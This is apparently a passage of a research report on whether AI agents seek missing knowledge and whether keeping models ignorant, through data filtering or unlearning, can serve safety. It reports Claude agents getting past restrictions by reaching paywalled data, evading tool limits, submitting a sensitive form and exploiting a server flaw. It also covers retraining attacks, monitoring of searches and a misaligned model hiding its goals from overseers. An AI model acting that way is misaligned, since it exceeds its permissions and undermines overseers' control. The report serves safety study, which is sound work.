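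But Soares's system already has the knowledge it needs, and training only stops it from using that knowledge directly. This is closer to a model that has learned to refuse questions than to one whose developers filtered out a subject. Restating a medical problem as a network wouldn't give the filtered model any medical knowledge. That model would need an outside source, so removing its access to one would stop it from filling the gap, but wouldn't stop Soares's system from using the workaround in the story.

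Something also has to trigger these habits. Soares's system notices that its reasoning keeps stopping, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered health questions fluently and wrongly. An agent that makes up an explanation of botulism meets no obstacle until someone complains or the task fails.

Soares calls the story fanciful and too specific to be likely. It is an illustration, not evidence that any existing system behaves this way. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked why the system would find such an elaborate way around its training instead of a more mundane one, and Soares agreed the question was fair. But a simpler workaround would strengthen the argument.

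Soares sees two possible remedies. One is to understand the system's thinking well enough to catch such combinations of habits as they form, which he considers much harder than people assume. The other is to create conditions in which deception really wouldn't help. For a knowledge gap, the equivalent would be to give the system only tasks where the missing knowledge wouldn't help.

### Tasks, standing goals and curiosity

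An agent with a single task has reason to learn only what will help before the task ends. A standing goal, such as keeping a factory's costs down year after year, gives it reason to explore subjects that might prove useful much later, as the handbook does over a hundred purchases. In both cases, the agent has reason to learn because the knowledge would help it achieve its goal.

Designers can instead make learning the goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes a theoretical agent that receives no rewards from a teacher and tries to explore its world as well as possible. If the agent that sorts butterfly photographs were curious in this way, it would have reason to read a medical handbook even though medicine would never affect its sorting.

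The details depend on how designers measure knowledge. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) sets out three versions, all of which use Bayesian probabilities over a set of possible worlds. In the Shannon version, the agent's utility for a series of observations is

−log ξ

where ξ is the probability it gave to that series. Unlikely observations earn more. The Square version uses −ξ, which also favours the unlikely. A third version, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, rewards how far an observation moves the agent's probabilities over its hypotheses:

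gain = Σ (new probability) × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Suppose an agent can either watch a screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at random, or open a door that it thinks has a 1/2 chance of hiding a staircase. The Shannon agent gets a reward of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits for every look at the screen but only 1 bit, once, for opening the door, so it would keep watching the screen. The Kullback-Leibler agent gets 1 bit from the door and nothing from the screen, because it already knows that the patterns are random and seeing them doesn't change its beliefs. In worlds without randomness, the Shannon and Square agents also behave as knowledge-seekers.

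Orseau et al. (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the Kullback-Leibler agent doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it could never escape and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

Knowledge-seeking agents are attractive partly because they have no incentive to cheat. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the AI safety organisation MIRI, Orseau discusses earlier work showing that some advanced agents would take control of their own inputs to maximise their reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from this because, as Orseau puts it, manipulation can't fake knowledge. For example, an agent that fed itself invented medical facts would learn only what it had invented.

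Even such an agent can overlook a subject. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that knowledge is an objective quantity only after someone has chosen the set of possible worlds and their starting probabilities. If none of the agent's hypotheses involves medicine, it expects no gain from exploring it. The most idealised versions avoid this by considering every world that a computer program could generate, which no real system can do.

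Curiosity is hard to test separately from a task. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for AI agents, includes one exercise in which agents search for answers to given questions and another in which they explore a computer system freely. But in the second, the researchers tell the agents that questions will follow, so even an agent with no curiosity has a reason to look around.

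## Do AI agents look for what they do not know?

Developers train AI agents mainly to complete tasks, and there is little sign so far that these agents seek knowledge their task doesn't require. Agents that seek knowledge for its own sake exist mostly in theory. Many current agents look something up when a question clearly calls for it, but they also search needlessly and answer from memory when they should check.

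### Deciding whether to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave 400 multiple-choice questions to five commercial models, each with access to its maker's search tool. Half the questions were on common knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the arms trade. The other half came from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed to be later than the models' training data. One question was which precious metal had fallen in price by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included an option for not having enough information.

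| Model | Searched on common-knowledge questions | Searched on news questions | Right on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% |

The researchers couldn't reliably interpret how the other two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had searched. Their software counted every answer from Gemini as a search.

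Mistral Small's failure is the most informative. It gave 191 valid responses to the news questions and searched on only 39 of them, but was right on 38 of those. On the 152 it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. Searching would probably have settled most of the 90. A general habit of abstaining can't fully explain why it didn't search, because without search tools the model abstained on 43% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the common-knowledge ones. It could tell the two groups apart but rarely used the difference to decide when to search.

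To rate the models, Pathirage and Srijomkwan calculated

score = (times the model acted on its gap − times it ignored it) / number of news questions

A model acts on a gap if it searches and then answers correctly. It ignores the gap if it doesn't search and then abstains or answers wrongly. Subtracting the gaps ignored from the gaps acted on gives Mistral Small a score of (38 − 110) / 191 = −0.38 and GPT-5 mini (154 − 6) / 200 = 0.74. The published scores, −0.51 and 0.72, are lower because they also penalise correct answers given without a search if another model judged the reasoning faulty. Counting abstention as ignoring the gap is debatable, and it accounts for most of Mistral Small's low score.

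The models didn't all receive the same instructions either. The researchers meant to tell each one to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but because of a software flaw, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. Grok received it and still searched on 90% of the news questions.

A bigger problem is that a question's wording can reveal that it needs a search. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a cue and 82% of those without, Grok on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. Pathirage and Srijomkwan therefore warn that their scores measure when particular products search and are not a strict measure of metacognition.

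GPT-5 mini and Grok searched far more often on news questions than on common knowledge questions even when neither had a time cue, so dates can't be the whole explanation. But an exact price or an unfamiliar company name may also signal that a question needs looking up. A question about gout has no such cues, so if the biology model without medicine had a search tool and relied on cues like these, it would treat gout as textbook knowledge and answer from memory.

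### Judging that help is needed, and getting it

Mistral Small's behaviour suggests that a model can recognise a gap in its knowledge without acting on it. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested recognising gaps and acting on them separately in 18 models, using 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required an outside tool, for example to get live data or private records. Others, such as translating or summarising, required none. The rest combined both kinds, as in a request to name the capital of France and give today's weather there.

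In one test, called "knowing", the model could not do the task and only had to list the tools it would need. In the other, called "acting", it worked normally while the researchers recorded the tools it used. They scored both lists against the correct one:

score = tools on both lists / tools on either list

If a task needs only a weather service and the model lists a weather service and an encyclopedia, it scores 1/2. If the task needs no tools and the model lists none, it scores 1. These are some of the average scores, as percentages:

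| Model | Tool needed: knowing | Tool needed: acting | No tool needed: knowing | No tool needed: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 81 | 94 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 84 | 24 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | 98 | 96 | 45 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Max | 99 | 96 | 13 | 19 |

Nearly every model judged almost perfectly on the tasks that needed a tool, but a model that always asked for whatever tools were available would do equally well. Qwen3-Max came close to doing this. It judged correctly on 99% of the tasks that needed a tool and 13% of those that didn't. Of the four models, only GPT-5 judged both kinds of task well. Its scores may be slightly inflated, since the researchers used GPT-5 to help build the benchmark.

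GPT-5 also often failed to act on its own correct judgement. On 39% of the tasks that needed no tool, it correctly listed none and then used one anyway. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on 42% of them, and wrongly listed a tool but then used none on only 8%. On the tasks that did need a tool, reasoning before acting helped some models a great deal. A Qwen3 model judged correctly but then acted wrongly on 44% of these tasks, while the version that reasoned first did so on 4%.

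These errors don't show up in ordinary success rates. Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tool, but it called tools on most of them. An unnecessary call doesn't always mean that a model misjudges its own knowledge, because a model that can translate a letter might still use a translation tool as a check. Li and colleagues count such checks as errors. They also note that the set of tasks that need a tool will change as models improve.

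In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave science questions to four Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Each model could answer directly or start exploring outside sources. All four explored 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on those they got right. The decision to explore therefore helped predict failure, but it may have reflected how hard the question would look to anyone rather than a gap in the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had to rule out the same possibility in their work on self-assessment.

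When a model explored and still got a question wrong, Ye and colleagues also had it name the capability it lacked. A stronger model then made its own diagnosis from several of the first model's attempts and the correct solution. On average, failures on which the two diagnoses agreed made up about 14% of all questions. A model that can name the missing capability has identified its gap more specifically than one that only declines to answer. But someone else had written the question, which showed the model where to look.

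### How training teaches a model when to search

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get a model to search at the right moments. The simplest is to instruct the model, for example, to search, draft an answer, criticise it and repeat until satisfied. Another is to fine-tune it on examples. Toolformer's developers trained it on text into which they had automatically inserted calls to a calculator or a search engine. Instructions and examples both limit the model to strategies that people or other programs have already demonstrated.

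Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try different strategies and rewards the ones that work. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and training compares them:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about a newly approved drug. In two, it searches and answers correctly, earning a reward of 1 each time. In the other two, it answers from memory and gets it wrong, earning 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the searching attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts, including searching.

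The formula also shows how a simple reward can lead to both needless searches and guessing. If the question is about the capital of France, all four attempts succeed, whether or not they searched. No attempt has an advantage, so the model does not learn to avoid needless searches. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can only help, so the model learns to guess when its search finds nothing.

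*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) measured needless searches by treating the point at which a model first reached the right answer as the ideal time to stop. On average, models made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, about 70% too many. Accuracy rose until about seven searches and then fell, while the number of tokens used per correct answer rose from 722 to more than 9,000.

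The 70% figure relies on hindsight, because a model doesn't know at the time that its answer is right. Some of the extra searches were probably sensible checks. The paper's main measure is the number of tokens used per correct answer.

Ye and colleagues designed a reward that pays a model for choosing well between searching and answering directly. For each question, they divide the model's attempts into those that explored and those that didn't, then compare how often each group was right. Suppose five attempts explore and four of them succeed, while three answer directly and one succeeds. Exploring wins by 0.80 to 0.33, so the attempts that explored can earn a bonus. If answering directly had clearly won, the direct attempts would have earned it. If the difference is small, or every attempt made the same choice, there is no bonus. The total is

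reward = 0.7 × task score + 0.3 × bonus

An exploring attempt's bonus depends on the quality of its queries and of the reusable note, or "skill", that it writes from what it finds. A bonus of 0.6 adds 0.18 to the score, so a correct attempt that explored scores 0.88, compared with 0.7 for a correct direct attempt at the same question.

This design tests what the model can do without searching, so nobody has to label in advance which questions need a search. But the reward penalizes only searches that lower accuracy, not those that make no difference to it.

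With this training and its saved notes, the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model across six subjects rose from 51.4% to 60.7%. A comparable search agent trained without the notes reached 57.7%. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 55.0%, while the trained search agent reached 54.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to search well, especially in the smaller model.

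### Models with very little to recall

One way to discourage a model from answering from memory is to have it learn fewer facts in training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used software to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with numbered placeholders. A model trained on a sentence about a physicist winning a prize can still learn how such sentences are written, but not who won the prize. The same software replaces the names in each user's question and restores them in the answer.

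The method removed most of the models' factual recall. In one 1.7-billion-parameter design, the ordinary version answered 27.3% of questions correctly on a test of remembered facts, while the knowledgeless version answered 2.1%. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the knowledgeless version scored higher than the ordinary version, 42.4% to 36.6%.

They then gave both versions a Wikipedia search tool and let them either search or answer directly. The table shows how often each version searched and how many of its answers the evidence did not support.

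| Test | Ordinary: searched | Knowledgeless: searched | Ordinary: unsupported answers | Knowledgeless: unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% | 56% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 38% | 49% | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 34% | 47% | 14.9% | 8.6% |

When the researchers automatically supplied Wikipedia passages instead, the knowledgeless model also abstained more often, for example on 19% of Natural Questions compared with 11%.

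These results show that a model with less factual knowledge relies more on outside evidence, but not that it recognises how little it knows. This model can recall about 2% of facts, so it ought to search on almost every factual question, but it answered about half of them directly. Its training seems to have changed its habits without teaching it to judge accurately how much it doesn't know.

The comparison has other limitations. The models were small, and the researchers fine-tuned them on examples from each test, which may explain some of their behavior. The placeholders themselves may also act as a cue. When an ordinary model has lost its knowledge of a subject, questions about that subject still contain familiar names, which tend to switch off the model's internal signal for "I can't answer".

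### Information that nobody asked for

In every case discussed so far, a question or task specified what the model needed to find out. An agent that fills its gaps on its own initiative would also have to follow up on things it finds by accident. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) calls this environmental curiosity and tests it by leaving the complete solution to a task where the agent is likely to find it.

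The researchers used three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, agents work at a command line; in SWE-Bench Verified, they fix faults in real software; and in AppWorld, they do everyday jobs, such as managing emails and calendars, through simulated apps. In the first two, the researchers put a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, described as returning the complete solution to the task.

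| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6% |

The gap was widest for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. On AppWorld, it read the command's description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%.

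A dislike of cheating is probably not the main reason agents ignore a file labelled "solution". Agents that had only a command line were about twice as likely to use the solution as agents that also had a tool for editing files, and a dislike of cheating wouldn't explain that difference. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the editing tool go straight to editing, following a pattern from their training, whereas agents without it have to look around first. With or without the tool, agents that used the solution typically did so in the first quarter of their work, so the tool seems to stop agents from looking at all rather than make them look later.

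More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench. After coming across the planted solution there, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time with low reasoning, 37% with medium and 46% with high. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting. Instructing agents to investigate every file they discovered produced the highest rates on Terminal-Bench, as well as the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solution. Even with the best settings combined, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

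Training on a narrow set of tasks made agents less curious. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model (the specialist) on AppWorld's own tasks and another (the generalist) on varied command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solution planted. The specialist succeeded on 44.2% of single attempts, compared with 34.5% for the generalist. Over ten attempts at each task, however, the generalist succeeded at least once on 69.0% of tasks and the specialist on 65.8%. The generalist also used the planted solution at least once on 41.5% of tasks, compared with 26.9% for the specialist. Specialised training had apparently taught the model a reliable routine but made it less likely to try other approaches.

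These planted solutions were deliberately obvious, and the signs that an agent lacks knowledge of a subject are much harder to notice. A hospital budget may mention cardiology without any indication that knowing about cardiology would be useful. An agent that passes over a file labelled "solution" is unlikely to look up heart disease after reading that budget.

### What curiosity would require

Developers often describe agents that generate varied ideas or try many approaches as curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that these agents mostly explore at random. They set out five conditions for real curiosity, based on earlier work with agents that learn by trial and error:

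1. The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes while it works.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the observations are no longer in front of it.
5. It chooses for itself what to investigate.

The first four make an agent curious within a subject that someone else has set, and the fifth makes it curious in the open-ended sense. The paper compares two agents investigating a new material, only one of which acts in order to learn. That agent holds competing hypotheses, works out what each one predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. The other produces a variety of hypotheses and tests them in any order, adding its failures to a growing record.

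According to the paper, most existing systems are closer to the first agent. Some rewards that researchers call "curiosity" encourage a model to produce unusual text, which teaches it nothing about the world. Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of useful programs, remembers what worked but doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them. AI systems for scientific discovery, such as AlphaEvolve, can choose their own approaches, but people define the problem and the measure of success.

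A few systems come closer:

- WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings and revises them as it acts. It receives no outside reward, and chooses its actions using signals from the hypotheses, such as how wrong its predictions were.
- SENSEI learns a model of its environment and goes where that model is most uncertain.
- AutoDiscovery runs experiments on real data and favours lines of inquiry that change its beliefs the most.

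AutoDiscovery gets nearest to choosing its own questions, but only within datasets that people supply.

The more a language model agent has read during a task, the better it predicts what will happen next, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this kind of learning may meet the first two conditions, but they argue that the agent still doesn't choose its actions for what it will learn, and that it loses the improvement once the material drops out of its context. Experiments on overcoming these limits are at an early stage. One that the paper cites trained an agent to choose whatever would most improve another model's predictions, but it worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

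The requirement that an agent retain what it learns seems unnecessary here. An agent that explored medicine for an hour and then forgot everything would still have sought out missing knowledge. The most important condition is that the agent chooses actions for what it can learn from them. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing this by offering the agent two actions that are equally useful for its task, one of which is more informative. A curious agent should prefer the informative one, and the preference should disappear when researchers switch off whatever internal signal rewards it for learning.

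When a language model's workings are hidden, researchers may not know which signal to switch off, but they can still check for the preference. The planted-solution experiments don't do this, because the solution was useful for the task. The exploration exercise in *MISR* doesn't either, because agents were told that questions would follow. Where nobody has run such a test, Amayuelas and colleagues treat curiosity as undemonstrated rather than absent.

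### When Claude went around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described some Claude agents going further to get information than the company had intended. The cases came from tests and everyday work inside the company, and in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some, it reached data that a website had reserved for authorised or paying users. In others, it got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

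Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found minimal, and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it reported earlier in the year. It has still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

When an agent gets past a paywall to reach data, persistence at its task explains the behaviour at least as well as a drive for knowledge does. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks will look for another way to get the data it needs when the usual way is closed. Persistence also accounts for the form and the server commands, which a desire to learn would not obviously explain. None of the behaviours that Anthropic lists involves collecting information irrelevant to the task.

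Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points toward persistence. It attributes the earlier, more serious incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models in those incidents were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the diagnosis may not fully apply here.

To distinguish persistence from a drive for knowledge, researchers could let an agent run into a restriction, then tell it that the task no longer needs the blocked data. An agent that is only persistent should stop trying to get the data, while one with a drive for knowledge should keep trying, or come back to it when it has time to spare.

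However, an agent can get past a restriction without a drive for knowledge. The factory's purchasing agent might read a forbidden handbook purely to save money, but it would need a reason to think the handbook would help. Claude's tasks gave Claude such a reason by calling for particular data. An agent that had never learned any medicine would have no such reason if it believed it could finish its task without medical knowledge.

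## Can a safety strategy rely on an AI system staying ignorant?

Some safety proposals depend on a model not acquiring the knowledge it lacks. Developers may want to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse the model, for example to make a biological weapon. Or they may want to keep a possibly *misaligned* model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, from learning things about itself or its overseers that would help it act against them. Most experiments so far concern misuse.

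Someone who wants to misuse a model already knows what to ask, so the model doesn't have to notice a gap in its own knowledge. Filtering the training data won't stop this person if the model can look up the answer, use a document the person supplies, work the answer out on request, or learn the subject through further training.

When developers withhold knowledge from a misaligned model, no user is prompting it to find that knowledge. The model itself has to suspect that something is missing, work out roughly what it is, have a goal that makes it worth finding, and have some way to find it. Current models seem poor at the first two, so for now ignorance probably protects better against a misaligned model than against a determined person. This protection doesn't cover knowledge that a model encounters in its work. A model that helps with AI research will read about how developers train and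 monitor models, whether or not it has noticed a gap in its knowledge.

### How well filtering works against misuse

*Deep Ignorance* studied models with public weights. After releasing such a model, the developer can't monitor its conversations or recall it, and an attacker can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred training steps.

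The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, designed a two-stage filter. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents related to hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents, so that a harmless article mentioning pathogens might be kept. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

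Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the models on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with older safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool could put it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, helped with this. But none of the defences held against attackers who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

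Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text, with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, filtering cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured against the 25% expected from guessing, the reduction is

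(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The model knew little about the subject even without filtering. If it got every question right that it knew and guessed on the rest, 33.7% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers and 30.8% to knowing about 8%. By the same calculation, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, whose training stopped when it scored 50%, knew about a third of the answers in its set. The Anthropic result is therefore weak evidence about how much knowledge a filter could remove from a model that knew the subject well.

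At this setting, filtering caused no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities. A stricter filter mainly risked lowering scores in chemistry and ordinary biology. The experiment also showed that it is hard to choose a filter in advance. The most accurate classifier the researchers tried was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored an F1 of 0.96 on test documents generated by a language model. But when they added it as a second step after a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the generated documents.

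Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, thinks the two experiments reach the same broad conclusion, but writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that they are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. In a later result that favours filtering, Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens worked better as models grew, and that with enough computing power, filtering could work despite errors in the labels. But their models were small, so the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested to hold for the models that companies sell.

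### Filtered models may not be as hard to retrain as they looked

The claim about resistance to retraining has held up less well. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the public *Deep Ignorance* models after rescaling some of their weights (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

To match queries with keys, attention multiplies their numbers together. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves each product the same, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before. But it may learn at a different speed. In the simplest case, a model has one query q and one key k, and only their product matters. If η is the size of a training step and g is how steeply the loss rises with the product, one step changes the product by about

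−η × g × (q² + k²)

When q = k = 1, the bracket is 2. When q = 8 and k = 1/8, the product is still 1, but the bracket is about 64, so the same step moves the product about 32 times as far. The effect is smaller in a full model, where many other weights also matter.

Rosati and colleagues gave each model 293 training updates on hazardous-biology questions and ran each attack three times. The table shows average accuracy on the questions used in the attack and on others held back from it.

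| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the whole gap on the first set of questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one on the held-back questions, even though its training data included all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to slow an attacker after accounting for scale.

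The held-back questions are the better test of whether a model has learned the subject, and they support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling closed about 9 of the 15 points between the filtered and unfiltered models on these questions. The remaining 6-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs, so it could be due to filtering or to chance. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original tests. The researchers describe their result as a limit on what filtering can *guarantee*, and accept that filtering may still be useful.

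They also prove that no guarantee can rest only on how much information a model contains. In their example, the input X is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is X itself. The model answers a × X, with a = 0 at release, so it always answers 0 and nobody could extract the right answer from it. The loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. One step is enough because the input already contains everything the model needs. The chess models that learned a missing rule from a small fraction of the usual data are a less extreme case.

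### Does search make filtering pointless?

Some critics of filtering think retraining doesn't matter, because even if a filter worked perfectly, a good agent could find the missing knowledge on the web and use it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to look, or monitor what it looks up. The critics argue that if these measures work, they would also stop the model from giving dangerous answers from memory, so the filter is unnecessary, and that if they fail, the filter doesn't help. The argument gets stronger as agents get better at research.

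A strategy that relies on ignorance is weakest for models with public weights, where the developer cannot monitor users. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only where people reach the model through a service the developer controls. Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that remain when someone downloads the weights. An attacker could connect a filtered model to a search engine, but would then depend on what the search engine returned.

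Filtering can also help when the developer runs the service, because the model then has to search for the dangerous information it lacks, and the developer can monitor those searches. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's answers misses 10% of dangerous ones, and a second monitor that reads its searches misses 20% of dangerous searches. An unfiltered model can answer from memory, so 10% of dangerous answers get through. A filtered model has to search first, so if the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% get through. If the same disguised requests fool both monitors, the figure could be as high as 10%, the same as without filtering.

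The objection is weaker against the second aim, because a misaligned model would first need a reason to search. Its searches might also reveal the misalignment. If an agent assigned to sort photographs started reading about how its developers monitor it, anyone reviewing its searches would have good reason to investigate.

### Keeping a model in the dark about its overseers

Advocates of removing alignment research from training data argue that a deceptive model would need to know that it is an AI system in training, what its overseers reward, and that they will test it before they trust it. It would be unlikely to work all this out from text on unrelated subjects such as gardening or French history. Much of the relevant writing is on a few forums and preprint servers and makes up a tiny share of any training set, so advocates think developers could remove most of it without much harm to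 the model's general abilities. They also argue that even an imperfect filter would make deception harder.

One objection is that developers want AI systems to help with alignment research, which requires knowing the field. The advocates answer that developers could train a general model without this material, test whether it is safe, and only then teach the subject to specialised copies. Developers might withhold information about the exact tests even from those copies. In other work, Chen and colleagues suggest that removing material about subverting safeguards might leave models both less able and less inclined to misbehave.

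In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) divides the knowledge worth removing by how hard it would be to rediscover. Some facts are nearly impossible to work out by thinking alone, including much of biology, especially virology, and most facts about a model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it and how governments regard that company. Removing them should help even if nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

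Other knowledge, such as known types of software flaw or ways a misaligned system might gain power, is easier to rediscover with enough thought. Roger still expects removing it to help if developers read a model's written reasoning, because the model would have to rediscover the knowledge where they could see it. AI systems that defend against such threats would keep the knowledge.

Roger also considers planting false facts. If 90% of the software flaws a model "knows" are invented, and it can't tell which, one it picks at random has a 10% chance of being real. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw could alert the developers, so even a model that knows many real flaws would take a large risk by trying.

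The proposal requires a way to confirm that the knowledge is gone. Roger and Aghyad Deeb developed a test that retrains an unlearned model on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and then asks about the others. The facts are unrelated, so learning the date of one event shouldn't help the model date another. If accuracy on the other facts rises sharply, the model still had that knowledge and retraining only made the model use it. For facts learned in pretraining, none of the unlearning methods they tried came close to halving accuracy on the other facts after retraining. Roger therefore regards current unlearning as closer to refusal training than to removing knowledge. He names filtering as one possible alternative, although a good enough filter may be very hard to build.

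Roger argues that even perfect removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. For example, someone who learns about security for a student competition can use that knowledge to break into a real system. Removal also can't stop a model from rediscovering what was removed, or learning it again from a document in the prompt. Roger expects models to be able to rediscover more as their abilities grow. Removal would therefore be most useful for the first AI systems that are both very useful and dangerous, and it wouldn't contain a system far more intelligent than people.

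### Hiding facts or shaping behaviour

Filtering might also change a model's behavior in ways that don't depend on its ignorance. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, warns in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained on many predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals.

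In the comments on the post, two readers took the proposal as an attempt to keep a model ignorant. Raemon expected an AI system to rediscover the missing ideas as it became superhuman, even if filtering completely prevented early bias toward bad behaviour. Raemon also wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to align much more capable AI, and didn't see how it could do that without knowing how alignment fails. David James agreed, and asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception even if developers removed every trace of it from the training data.

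TurnTrout replied that both had misunderstood. The argument is about whether repeated statements that AI deceives make a model more likely to deceive, and it holds even if the model eventually finds out that deception exists. The post compares this with training a model on more mathematics than computer code, which would make the model more mathematically minded, but which nobody would call a trick to hide the existence of code. TurnTrout suspects that a model that later worked out the ideas in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would not adopt the book's assumptions about AI as its own character, and proposes an experiment to measure how much including a summary of the book in the training text changes a model's view of itself.

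Raemon answered that they probably agreed about current models, but that deception by AI systems less intelligent than people doesn't matter very much. Their remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how long an early disposition lasts. Filtering could help even after a model has rediscovered everything that was filtered out, if its character persists as it becomes more capable, but it may help little if a much more capable successor works out its own goals from scratch.

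Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, doubted that removing stories about AI would remove the disposition. The post traced one model's stated wish to keep functioning to a script about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that resists being switched off. Schoen noted that the second most influential text was about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model could learn about self-preservation from almost any adventure story, so filtering out stories about AI would leave plenty of examples.

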